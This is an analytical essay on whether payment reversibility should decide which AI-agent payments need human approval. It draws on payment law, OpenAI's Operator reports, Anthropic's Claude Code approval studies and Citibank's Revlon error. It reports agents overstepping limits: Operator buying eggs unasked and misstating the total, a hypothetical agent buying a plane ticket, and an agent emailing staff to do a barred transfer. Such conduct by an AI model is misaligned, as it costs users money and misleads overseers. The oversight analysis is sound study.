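# Reversibility and cancellation periods as tests of which automated payments need human approval

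## What it means for a payment to be reversible

A payment is reversible if someone can stop it, or get the money back, after the payer has given the instruction to pay. How easily this can be done depends on the type of payment and how much time has passed. A company can usually make a phone call to cancel a bank transfer scheduled for next Friday, but it can't do the same for an instant transfer that arrived ten seconds ago.

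Software can now send money without a person confirming each payment. This includes AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that can take actions such as placing orders. An agent that misreads an invoice can pay the wrong sum before anyone checks. Asking a person to confirm every payment would catch some of these errors, but it would also remove much of the reason for using an agent. One proposed compromise is to require approval only for payments that nobody can undo. However, "undo" can mean several different things in payments, and most of them can apply to a single bank transfer at different points within a week.

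### One payment from instruction to settlement

Suppose a manufacturer in New Mexico owes a supplier $20,000. On Monday the manufacturer's AI agent instructs its bank to pay the supplier on Friday through FedNow, the instant payment system that the US Federal Reserve Banks run. This is a push payment, meaning the payer's side sends the money.

The bank holds the instruction until Friday because FedNow does not accept future-dated messages. Until then, the firm can cancel on its own and for any reason under section 4A-211 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states enact. The New Mexico Statutes, *Cancellation and amendment of payment order* (2018), include the rule with the drafters' comments, and New York has the same rule in *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*. The firm can cancel by phone, electronically or in writing, if the message passes any agreed security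 check and gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts the order. According to the drafters' comments, a bank normally executes an order with no later date soon after receiving it. The firm would then have had very little time to cancel, but it has most of a week because its agent chose a later date.

On Friday the bank accepts the firm's order by sending its own payment order to FedNow. From then on, the firm can cancel only if the bank agrees and also cancels the order it has just sent. FedNow checks the message and passes it to the supplier's bank. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026), that bank can accept the payment, reject it, or accept it without yet crediting the supplier. If the time limit for the exchange expires before the supplier's bank has answered, FedNow rejects the payment. The whole exchange takes seconds, so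 there is hardly ever time to cancel.

If the supplier's bank accepts, the payment settles. Settlement becomes final when FedNow records the debit or credit, or when it notifies the supplier's bank of the credit, whichever comes first. After this point, called payment finality, the payment system treats the payment as complete and the sender can no longer withdraw it. CPMI and IOSCO's *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, the standards that international committees of central banks and securities regulators set for payment systems, require every system to define that point clearly. Each system must also define when a participant can no longer revoke a payment that has not yet settled, which may be earlier. CPMI's *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems* describes final settlement as "a legally defined moment". A supplier who knows that moment has passed can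 ship the goods or spend the money without worrying that the payment will be undone.

If the supplier's bank has reason to think the supplier is not entitled to the payment, it can accept the $20,000 without crediting the supplier's account. It then normally has until midnight Eastern Time on the next business day to pay the supplier or send the money back. The payment between the two banks is already final, and the manufacturer has no say in what the supplier's bank decides.

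Once the supplier has the money, the manufacturer's bank can only send a return request, normally within 60 days of settlement, though reports of fraud can come later. The supplier's bank may return all of the money, part of it or none, and should answer by the end of the next business day, or within ten business days if it needs to investigate. Any return is made as a new payment.

The law also allows the supplier's bank to agree to cancel the original payment, but only if nobody authorised the order or the sender mistakenly paid twice, paid someone not entitled to the money, or paid too much. A firm that simply regrets a purchase does not qualify. If the manufacturer owed $2,000 and its agent added a zero, the supplier's bank could consent to a cancellation, but it would be free to refuse. The drafters' comments in the New Mexico Statutes acknowledge that a bank may not want to alienate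 its own customer. Even if the bank consents, the supplier may be entitled to keep the $2,000 it was owed. Recovering the other $18,000 depends on the law of mistake and restitution, and a court would have to settle any dispute.

### Four degrees of reversibility

The manufacturer's position worsened in stages, and other types of payment sit at different points on the same scale.

| Degree | What it takes to get the money back | Example |
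| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancellable by the sender | The sender's decision alone | A scheduled transfer, before its deadline |
| Reversible by right | A reason that the rules recognise, whatever the recipient wants | A card payment |
| Recoverable by consent or court order | The recipient's agreement, or a judgment | A completed instant transfer |
| Irrecoverable | Nothing the sender can invoke | A cryptocurrency transfer |

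Calling a scheduled transfer "cancellable" means little without a deadline, and the deadline varies a good deal with the law that applies. In the United Kingdom, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* normally bar a customer from revoking an order once the bank has received it. If the customer and bank have agreed on a payment date, however, the customer can revoke the order until the end of the business day before, which is Thursday for a Friday payment. After that, the customer needs the bank's agreement, and the bank may charge for the revocation if the contract allows. In the United States, the federal rule on *Preauthorized transfers* (eCFR) lets consumers stop such a transfer by telling the bank at least three business days ahead, which is Tuesday for a Friday payment. The Federal Reserve's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E* limits "preauthorized" to transfers that recur at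 regular intervals, so this right does not cover a single payment scheduled for next week.

In a card payment, the recipient collects the money. Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) explains that the buyer gives the card details to the merchant, whose bank starts the process by sending a request through the card network. The buyer can later seek a chargeback, a reversal under the network's rules that does not need the merchant's consent. According to CardPaymentOptions' *How to Fight Chargebacks*, a guide for merchants, the cardholder gives the bank a reason, and the bank then provisionally credits the cardholder and takes the money back from the merchant. The merchant can produce evidence only after that, whereas with an instant transfer the payer has to try to recover the money.

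Buyers can have months to dispute a card payment. Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*, a notice of rule changes for 2021, covered goods that never arrived because the merchant had become insolvent. It allowed disputes up to 120 days after the last date the buyer expected delivery, but no more than 540 days after the payment was processed. Chargeflow's *Visa Chargeback Dispute Rules, Fees & Time Limits (2026 Playbook)* (2025), updated in October 2026, still lists 120 days as the usual limit and 540 as the maximum. Under these limits, a buyer who paid on 1 March for delivery on 1 June could open a dispute as late as 29 September.

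A buyer can reverse a card payment only for a reason that the network accepts, and the merchant may still win the dispute. Reversal also costs money. Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025) puts the average cost to a merchant at $128 per chargeback, in outside fees and internal work, and the cost to a US financial institution at about $9 to $10 per dispute. The merchant's cost is small compared with a $20,000 invoice but about three times the value of a $40 order.

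In *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account number?*, Visions Federal Credit Union tells customers that instant payments are final and that there is no guarantee of recovering funds sent to the wrong account.

Even when a payment cannot be reversed, the customer may still get money back from another source. The Federal Reserve's *Commentary on Regulation J* (2022) describes a consumer who reports in time that a FedNow transfer was unauthorised. Federal consumer law can require the consumer's bank to give a refund even though the bank has no right to reverse the payment it sent. The original payment stands, and the bank bears the loss unless it can recover the money. Such a refund is compensation, a later action that makes up for an earlier one without restoring everything as it was. This protection has a large gap because, according to Vixio's *Fed Issues Final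 Rule On FedNow Transfers*, US federal law gives no refund to consumers whom a scammer tricks into making the payment themselves, which is usually called authorised push payment fraud.

In a cryptocurrency system such as Bitcoin, the sender signs a transfer with a secret key and broadcasts it to a network of computers that keep a shared record. The sender can sometimes replace the transfer before the network records it. After that, each new batch of records makes the transfer harder to reverse, and within about an hour reversal is practically impossible. There is no receiving bank to ask for a return, and the recipient's address need not reveal a name. Recovery is still sometimes possible, because an honest recipient can send the money back, a court can order an identified recipient to return it, and the companies behind some tokens can freeze them, but the sender cannot count on any of these.

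### Approval, cancellation and silence

Human approval and cancellation periods are two common ways to give a person the chance to stop a bad payment by an agent. With human approval, the payment happens only if a person says yes. With a cancellation period, the payment is held or can be called back for a fixed time, then goes through unless someone has cancelled it. The two can produce the same result when the person is attentive, but if nobody responds, the payment goes through only under a cancellation period.

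Suppose the manufacturer's agent enters the $20,000 invoice at 5 p.m. on Friday, and the owner doesn't check messages until Monday morning. If the firm requires approval, the money is still in its account on Monday, and a genuine supplier has had to wait over the weekend. If the firm uses a 24-hour cancellation period instead, the money leaves at 5 p.m. on Saturday, since FedNow runs every day. A genuine supplier is paid sooner, but if the invoice was forged, the owner finds out a day and a half after the last chance to stop the payment.

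Payment rules already cancel some payments and let others go through when no one acts, mostly without any person involved. If a receiving bank doesn't answer FedNow in time, the payment fails. A payment order that a bank hasn't accepted also lapses by law five business days after its due date. A scheduled transfer, by contrast, goes out on its date unless the customer intervenes.

A delay before a payment becomes a form of approval or a cancellation period only once someone decides what happens if the payer does not respond. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a British bank with reasonable grounds to suspect that a payment order results from fraud by a third party may hold the payment while it contacts the payer to establish whether to execute the order. The bank must tell the payer the reason for the hold, which can last no longer than the end of the fourth business day after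 the bank received the order. The provision does not specify what happens if the payer does not respond, and the decision remains with the bank.

### The rule, and why size is a separate question

Under the rule being tested, software may send on its own any payment that someone can still cancel or reverse, but a person must approve all others.

Read strictly, the rule requires approval for instant transfers as well as for cryptocurrency, because the sender cannot count on a return that depends on the recipient's goodwill or on a lawsuit. It exempts card payments and scheduled transfers. The firm could easily qualify for the exemption by holding each of its agent's instructions for a day before passing it to the bank. Every FedNow payment would then be cancellable for that day and final afterwards. The delay protects people only if someone learns of the payment and looks at it in time, which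 the rule as worded does not require.

Reversibility also doesn't depend on the size of the payment. It concerns how much of a mistaken payment the sender can expect to recover, whereas size determines how much there is to lose in the first place. FedNow carries payments as small as one cent, and they are as final as a $20,000 payment. Under the rule, a person would have to approve a two-dollar instant transfer, but an agent could schedule a two-million-dollar transfer for next week without approval.

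A threshold, the amount above which a check applies, deals with the two-dollar case but misses large sums split into small payments. Under a $1,000 threshold, an agent can still send $20,000 in a hundred payments of $200, and if they are instant transfers, the firm will have to request a hundred separate returns.

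## OpenAI's rule for large irreversible transactions, and how approval works in practice

OpenAI published an early form of the rule in December 2023 that took transaction size into account. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues argued that some decisions may be too important to delegate to an agent if there is even a small chance of error. Their example was an agent that starts an "irreversible large financial transaction" on its own. They offered the white paper as a starting point for discussion and listed open questions for each practice they suggested.

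### The 2023 white paper

For decisions of this kind, Shavit and colleagues wanted the user to authorise the action beforehand. For a wider range of actions, they suggested a lighter check, in which the company running the agent gives the user a ledger of its actions. This slows the agent much less than approving each step, but the user sees a mistake only after the agent has made it. The white paper therefore adds that actions the user can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

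Together, these two suggestions come close to the rule under test. However, the white paper's example is a large, irreversible transaction, so it gives no reason to require human approval for a two-dollar instant transfer. The ledger is also a safeguard only if somebody reads it, whereas the rule exempts reversible payments even if nobody checks them.

In another example from the white paper, a user who lives outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices only when it is too late for a refund. The ticket was evidently refundable when the agent bought it, so the rule would have let the purchase through without approval. Shavit and colleagues used the example to discuss who should be accountable. The company running the agent could have required explicit approval, for instance, or the airline could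 have required a person's consent.

They also had doubts about approval itself. A user needs enough context to understand what a "yes" will do. If an agent asks the New Mexico manufacturer to approve $20,000 for a known supplier, the request can be accurate in every detail and still leave out that the firm paid the same invoice last week. A user who faces many requests also has less time to think about each one. Shavit and colleagues asked what would keep approval from turning into a "rubber stamp", and mentioned minimum review times as one possibility without recommending them.

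OpenAI also left open how far the need for approval should depend on an agent's measured reliability. A rule based only on reversibility applies the same checks to an agent that gets one payment in fifty wrong as to one that gets one in a million wrong.

An agent may also find a way around a restriction. The white paper describes an agent that isn't allowed to take an action but can send email, and persuades someone else to take the action for it. In a company, the agent might email someone in accounts and ask them to make the transfer. A person would then have sent the money, but based on what the agent had told them.

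### Confirmations in Operator

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser much as a person does. According to the accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), staff decided which actions needed a check by sorting tasks and actions based on how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the result. OpenAI then trained Operator to ask for human approval, which it calls confirmation, before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. It also trained Operator to refuse banking transactions and barred it from buying or selling stocks.

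Reversibility was only part of OpenAI's test. The report's example of a purchase that needs a safeguard is a pair of shoes. Operator had to ask for approval even though a buyer can often return shoes.

OpenAI also told Operator when to ask for approval. The agent's instructions, partly published in Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (2025), were to ask before the final step of a purchase, but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. This limits the number of requests and places the check after earlier errors have had time to build up. The white paper had warned that rare errors compound over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will complete a fifty-step task without error only about 61% of the time.

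To find out how often Operator made mistakes without these safeguards, OpenAI gave it 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, including purchases and email management. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Someone could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes, and OpenAI judged the other five to be irreversible to some degree or possibly severe. In those five cases, Operator:

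- sent an email to the wrong recipient
- removed email labels in bulk, in two separate cases
- set a medication reminder for the wrong date
- ordered the wrong item for food delivery

Only the food order involved a payment, and the medication reminder could have done more harm than any of the others. The sample was also small. If the prompts were a random sample of what users ask for, 13 errors in 100 would be consistent with a true error rate between about 8% and 21%.

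OpenAI reported that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%, but did not explain how it reached that figure. In a separate test of 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. The test did not measure whether a user who saw the request would have noticed that something was wrong.

### The $31 eggs

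Within weeks, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler encountered one of the failures. In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025), he describes asking Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He had logged Operator in to grocery delivery services, which also let it use the credit cards saved there.

Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart, another delivery service. Fowler walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later a credit card app sent a purchase alert. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and accepted $18.24 in fees and tip, for a total of $31.43. It had not asked for confirmation, and it reported the total as $19.68.

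OpenAI told the newspaper that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and said it was working on stricter confirmation requirements.

The eggs were a card purchase, so the rule under test would not have required approval. OpenAI's own, broader rule did require it, but that rule failed because it relied on Operator, which had misread the request, to recognise that it was about to buy something and stop to ask. A shop, a card issuer or a wallet that enforces a mandate could hold the payment until the customer answers, regardless of how the agent interpreted the request.

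Fowler found out about the purchase quickly because the card company sent an alert. Operator's account of the purchase understated the cost by $11.75. The eggs arrived, and a chargeback on so small an order would probably have cost more than it recovered.

### Later tests and the current rule

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) replaced the model behind Operator and repeated the 607-task test. The new version asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where it should have, including all those that involved financial transactions.

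OpenAI did not say how many financial transactions the set included. An even split across the 20 categories would make it about 30, and an agent that fails to ask almost 10% of the time could still pass 30 tests in a row by luck. OpenAI also did not say whether the set included requests like Fowler's, in which the user asks only for a search but the agent buys something.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) describes a successor that combines Operator's browsing with research tools. This agent also asked for confirmation before 100% of the financial transactions in its test. The table compares the three agents on confirmations of all kinds and on how often they refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts.

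| Agent | Confirmation rate as first reported | Confirmation rate in the July 2025 report | Refusal of high-stakes financial tasks, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator, January 2025 version | 92% | 90.8% | 92% |
| Operator, May 2025 version | 94% | 92.1% | 98% |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 91.0% | 89% |

Both versions of Operator scored lower in July than when OpenAI first reported on them, so a gap of a point or two between agents means little. OpenAI also considered the 91.0% an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were scoring errors. The drop in refusals from 98% to 89% is harder to dismiss, and it concerns the tasks closest to the white paper's example. An agent that failed to refuse a transfer might still have asked for confirmation first, but OpenAI did not report how often an agent did neither.

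OpenAI added a "watch mode" for sensitive settings, such as bank or email accounts. The agent pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. This stops the agent from continuing after the user walks away, as Fowler did, but having to stay and watch takes up most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

OpenAI has since withdrawn both products. Its help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which has its own browser running on a remote computer. Under the current rule, set out in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent should ask for confirmation before an action that could be hard to reverse or that creates a financial, legal or other real-world commitment, such as a payment. Under this wording, a payment needs approval even if the payer could easily reverse it. Permission to visit a website does not count as permission to buy something there.

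A task in this browser can continue after the user closes the computer, but it pauses when it needs confirmation, so no payment goes out just because the user is away. OpenAI told users in an earlier version of the page to keep to sites that required no sign-in or payment. It has since let the agent do more but still requires approval for purchases.

Users can relax some of the checks when ChatGPT acts through a connected app instead of the browser. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", which lets ChatGPT take supported actions without further prompts. OpenAI says purchases may need additional review, and it does not offer a lasting "Always allow" for actions that need additional safety review.

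### When people approve without looking

OpenAI's tests measured whether an agent asks for approval. The best evidence on how people respond comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concerns programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

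A high acceptance rate does not prove that reviewers have stopped checking requests. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will accept 97, but a careless reviewer could also accept 97 by refusing the wrong three. To tell them apart, someone has to add a test request that a careful reviewer would refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the request.

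Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more requests. Shavit and colleagues had feared this pattern. However, Anthropic did not report whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If it did not, some of the decline could reflect differences between the testers who saw the command early and those who saw it late.

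Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which software blocks actions it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped six that auto mode had let through, and the remaining 110, about 10%, got past both.

These figures call for caution because Anthropic published them to justify making auto mode the default, a change that makes its product faster to use. The testers were not protecting their own code or money, and someone sending $20,000 of their own may read more carefully. A payment request is also easier to understand than a line of code, since almost anyone can check a name and an amount. But a professional who read the commands in the study would clearly see that they were dangerous, while a forged invoice looks like a real one. The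 study gives good reason to doubt that people catch errors in long runs of similar requests, but its 13.6% figure is not an estimate for payments.

Anthropic found a similar difference in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. The model found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

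Users looked harder at some requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Many of them may have preferred another approach, so the figure does not measure how well people catch errors. But it suggests that users will engage with a request that comes once per task and explains what the agent intends to do. For payments, that favours one request covering a day's invoices, with the unusual ones marked, over a separate prompt for each invoice.

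Users who tire of approval requests can also switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the permission system or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

### How many actions would need approval

If people tire of frequent requests, systems could ask only about actions that nobody can undo, as the rule proposes. This would keep requests rare only if such actions are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls made through the service that lets other companies build on its models. A tool call is a single use of an outside tool, such as reading a file or sending a message. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

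Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons, though they checked the method against internal data where possible. They also could not always tell real actions from tests. One group of calls consisted of agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, and the researchers could not determine whether the trades actually took place.

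The figure also counts calls rather than tasks. Suppose an agent makes 124 calls to read emails, open invoices and look up suppliers, and then sends one instant transfer. Irreversible actions make up 0.8% of its calls, but money leaves the account every time the agent runs. Anthropic acknowledged that sampling by call gives more weight to work with many steps, such as programming, which accounted for nearly half of the sampled calls. Finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent.

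A business that uses an agent mainly to pay bills would therefore get far more requests than one would expect from the 0.8% figure. If the manufacturer's agent paid sixty invoices a day by instant transfer, the owner would get sixty requests, and the last ten would come after the point where Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in twenty. Restricting the rule to large transactions, as the white paper does, would help because small invoices would not need approval.

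Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls. It treats this as an upper limit because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of calls in the simplest tasks but only 67% in the most complex. One explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

### From approving to interrupting

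The same Anthropic study found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose over a similar range of experience, from 5% at around ten sessions to about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

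Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. It concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the data have other possible explanations, some of which it lists. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Approval is also on by default for new users, so part of the change may come from people adjusting their settings. An interruption also doesn't always mean that the user caught a dangerous action. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, users found Claude slow, stuck or excessive.

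Programming also suits this style of supervision unusually well because users can test code before releasing it and can often restore an earlier version. Anthropic notes that the shift may be slower in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

Interrupting a payment is harder still. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and an instant transfer can settle faster than that. A user who sees the wrong amount can stop the agent from sending another payment, but can stop the first only if it has a cancellation period.

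## Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders

Banks often require several employees to approve a large payment in turn, which is a stricter check than having a single user answer an agent's prompts. On 11 August 2020, three people working for Citibank approved a payment of $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company. The bank also mistakenly sent the lenders $894 million of its own money. Some lenders refused to return it, and Citibank took 28 months to reach agreement with the last of them.

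### What the staff meant to do

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan that Revlon had taken out in 2016, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. Revlon did not have to repay the principal until September 2023. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022), five lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share in a newer one at the time of the error, and Revlon owed them the interest that had built up. For convenience, Revlon decided to pay interest to all the lenders, and it sent Citibank only enough to cover that interest.

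The easiest and perhaps the only way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. The staff would then direct the principal to a "wash account", which kept the money inside the bank.

By default, however, Flexcube sent any payment out of the bank by wire. To prevent this, the user had to tick boxes on a menu and enter the wash account number beside each one. Citibank's manual required this for three fields, but the employee did it for only one.

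| Field | Required by the manual | Entered on 11 August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONT | Wash account | Not set |
| FUND | Wash account | Not set |
| PRINCIPAL | Wash account | Wash account |

The mistake is easy to understand, since the staff wanted to keep the principal in the bank. The law firm Lowenstein pointed out that the user had clearly directed "PRINCIPAL" to an internal ledger account.

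### Three approvals of the same mistake

Under Citibank's "six-eye" procedure, a "maker" enters a payment, a "checker" verifies it, and an "approver" gives final approval. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, a contractor based in India, and the approver was a Citibank senior manager in Delaware. The checker told the approver by email that the principal was set to go to the wash account. The approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

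All three believed that setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough, so the entry looked correct to them. The commands that Anthropic's testers had approved were visibly dangerous, but Citibank's staff could have read every field carefully and still approved the payment. To catch the error, one of them would have needed to know what Flexcube did when the other two fields were empty.

The checker had one more chance to stop the payment. As he released it, he saw a warning that "Funds will be sent out of the bank", with a prompt to continue but no amount. He expected the interest to leave the bank, so the warning fitted the payment he had in mind, and he clicked "YES". A warning that gave the total, about $902 million, would have been much harder to misread.

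Just before 7 p.m., after the payment had gone out, the maker sent the checker screenshots that listed both $7.8 million and $894 million under "Amount Paid". The maker saw nothing wrong because he assumed Flexcube had paid the larger sum into the wash account.

Adding approvers helps most when they make different mistakes. If three people each miss one error in ten, independently, only one error in a thousand gets past all of them. But if they share a false belief about the software, three are no more likely than one to catch an error that follows from it. Similarly, several approvers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit later authorised a theft that their screens did not show. Citibank's procedure was better suited to catching a mistyped account number than a shared misunderstanding. A simple automatic check comparing the outgoing total with the money Revlon had sent in would have caught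 the $894 million error, whatever the staff believed about the software's fields.

The rule would have required human approval for these wires, but they already had three approvals at Citibank. The rule could also have done worse than Citibank's procedure. The staff thought the principal was moving between internal accounts, where the bank could reverse an entry on its own. An AI agent with the same belief would have asked for approval of the $7.8 million but sent the $894 million without asking, because it would have considered that transfer reversible.

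### Asking for the money back

The checker discovered the error at about nine the next morning, during his routine comparison of the previous day's credits and debits. He and the approver first suspected a software fault, and the approver warned his team that the wash account was not working. Citibank began sending recall notices at about 2:25 p.m., almost five hours after the checker first reported the problem.

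Citibank asked the lenders to return the money it had mistakenly sent them all on the same day. Investment managers acting for about 200 lenders returned about $385 million, or about 43% of the principal. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million.

Those who refused to return the money had a strong financial reason. Investors doubted that Revlon could repay its debts, and the loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. A lender who returned $1 million would have held a claim on Revlon worth perhaps $200,000 to $300,000. At those prices, keeping the money was worth roughly $350 million to $400 million to the lenders behind the ten managers.

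Relations were also poor. Nine of the ten managers had already authorised a lawsuit against Revlon and Citibank over a refinancing that they argued had stripped the loan of valuable collateral. Their representative filed it at 2:06 p.m. on 12 August, about twenty minutes before the first recall notices went out.

Citibank sued the ten managers within days, and the trial court temporarily barred them from moving the money.

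### The discharge-for-value rule

New York law generally requires people to return money they receive by mistake, even if the payer was careless. A recipient can refuse if it has relied on the payment so heavily that repaying it would be unjust. The discharge-for-value rule also lets a creditor keep the money when someone else mistakenly pays off what a debtor owes, provided that the creditor did not mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake.

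New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, adopted the rule in *Banque Worms v. BankAmerica Intern* (1991). An Australian company, Spedley Securities, had told its bank to repay a loan from Banque Worms, then changed its mind and named a different payee. Its bank mistakenly sent Banque Worms $1,974,267.97. The court let Banque Worms keep the money because the loan was due and it had demanded repayment. The court reasoned, in a passage the Second Circuit later quoted, that a recipient who is entitled to a payment and doesn't know of any error "should not have to wonder whether it may retain the funds".

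A court can order a recipient to repay even a final payment, so finality alone does not give the recipient this protection. Suppose the New Mexico manufacturer cancels its $20,000 payment on Thursday, but its bank sends it anyway on Friday. If New York's rule applied, a supplier whose invoice was already due and who did not know about the cancellation could keep the money, even though the manufacturer had cancelled correctly and on time.

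After a trial in December 2020, Judge Jesse Furman ruled in February 2021 that Revlon's lenders could keep the money. He found that the lenders' managers had reasonably believed the payment was intentional. Each lender had received exactly what Revlon owed it, and it seemed very unlikely that a bank as sophisticated as Citibank would send nearly $1 billion by accident.

The payments matched what each lender was owed because staff had entered the transaction as a full repayment and the software had calculated each lender's share correctly. A mistyped sum would probably have looked stranger to the lenders and given Citibank a stronger case at trial.

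Furman later refused to keep the money frozen while Citibank appealed. Citibank feared it might struggle to recover the money even if it won, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary, *Judge Says Revlon Lenders Can Access Citi's Mistaken Loan Payment*. The decision came in May, and Citibank had seven days to take the matter to the appeals court (Lee, 2021, *In Citibank Wire Transfer Case Money Not To Be Returned*).

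### The appeal

In September 2022, the Second Circuit overturned the trial ruling. It held that the discharge-for-value rule protects only creditors who are entitled to the money when they receive it. Banque Worms had been entitled to its repayment, but Revlon's loan was not due until three years after Citibank's payment.

They also held that the lenders had enough warning signs to count as having notice of the mistake. The opinion lists four:

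- Citibank had not told the lenders that an early repayment was coming, although the loan agreement required notice.
- Revlon seemed unable to pay. The lawsuit against it alleged that its debts exceeded its assets by as much as $1.71 billion.
- With the loan trading so cheaply, Revlon could have bought much of it back for far less than its face value.
- Four days earlier, Revlon had made an offer to other creditors in order to keep this same loan from falling due early.

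A phone call to Citibank would have exposed the mistake, but none of the ten managers made one. Six of them did not know the principal had been paid until the recall notices arrived. The judges acknowledged that the lenders had nothing to gain by asking, since learning of the mistake sooner would not have saved them money. The judges therefore considered what a prudent investor would have done if an undetected mistake could have caused a loss. A payer can't count on a recipient to question a strange payment, even though the law may expect the recipient to do so.

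Whether Citibank could recover the money was not obvious even to the appeals court. Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the opinion, disclosed that he and one colleague had first planned to refer the question to New York's highest court, but changed course partly because a referral would normally have added at least a year. Anyone classifying the payment as reversible or irreversible in August 2020 would have had to guess at a point of law on which experienced judges later disagreed.

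Leval, writing only for himself, also doubted that the rule covers a payment nobody intended to make. The bank in the Banque Worms case had meant to repay the loan but was mistaken about its instructions, whereas Citibank had not meant to repay anything. If other courts accepted this distinction, recovery of a payment made by an AI agent could depend on whether the agent had decided to pay a debt its owner no longer wanted to pay or had sent the money because of a software fault. The parties had not argued the point, and the court did not decide it.

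The court refused the lenders' request for a larger group of judges to review the ruling, according to American Banker's *Citi's $500 million win holds, with Revlon lenders denied review*. In December 2022, Insurance Journal's *Citi, Revlon Lenders Reach Deal Over $500M Accidental Payment* reported an agreement with all ten lenders. The case ended after the last holdouts agreed to return their share, according to Bloomberg News's *Citigroup's $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank's Victory*.

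Recovering the money did not undo the other effects of the mistake. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (Irish Times, 2025), a reprint of a Financial Times report, links the Revlon payment to large fines, orders from regulators to fix Citigroup's controls, and the removal of its chief executive.

### An $81 trillion error that stayed inside the bank

The same article describes a much larger mistake in April 2024 that Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, corrected within hours. Four payments totalling $280, meant for a customer's account in Brazil, had become stuck after a check for possible sanctions violations. Citigroup's technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but did not.

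A second employee assigned to check the transaction also missed the error, and the bank credited the account with $81 trillion. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit appeared, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later.

Anyone who compared the amount with the original payments should have noticed this error, unlike the Revlon one. The Irish Times does not report what the second employee saw, so it is unclear whether that person was careless or had a confusing screen.

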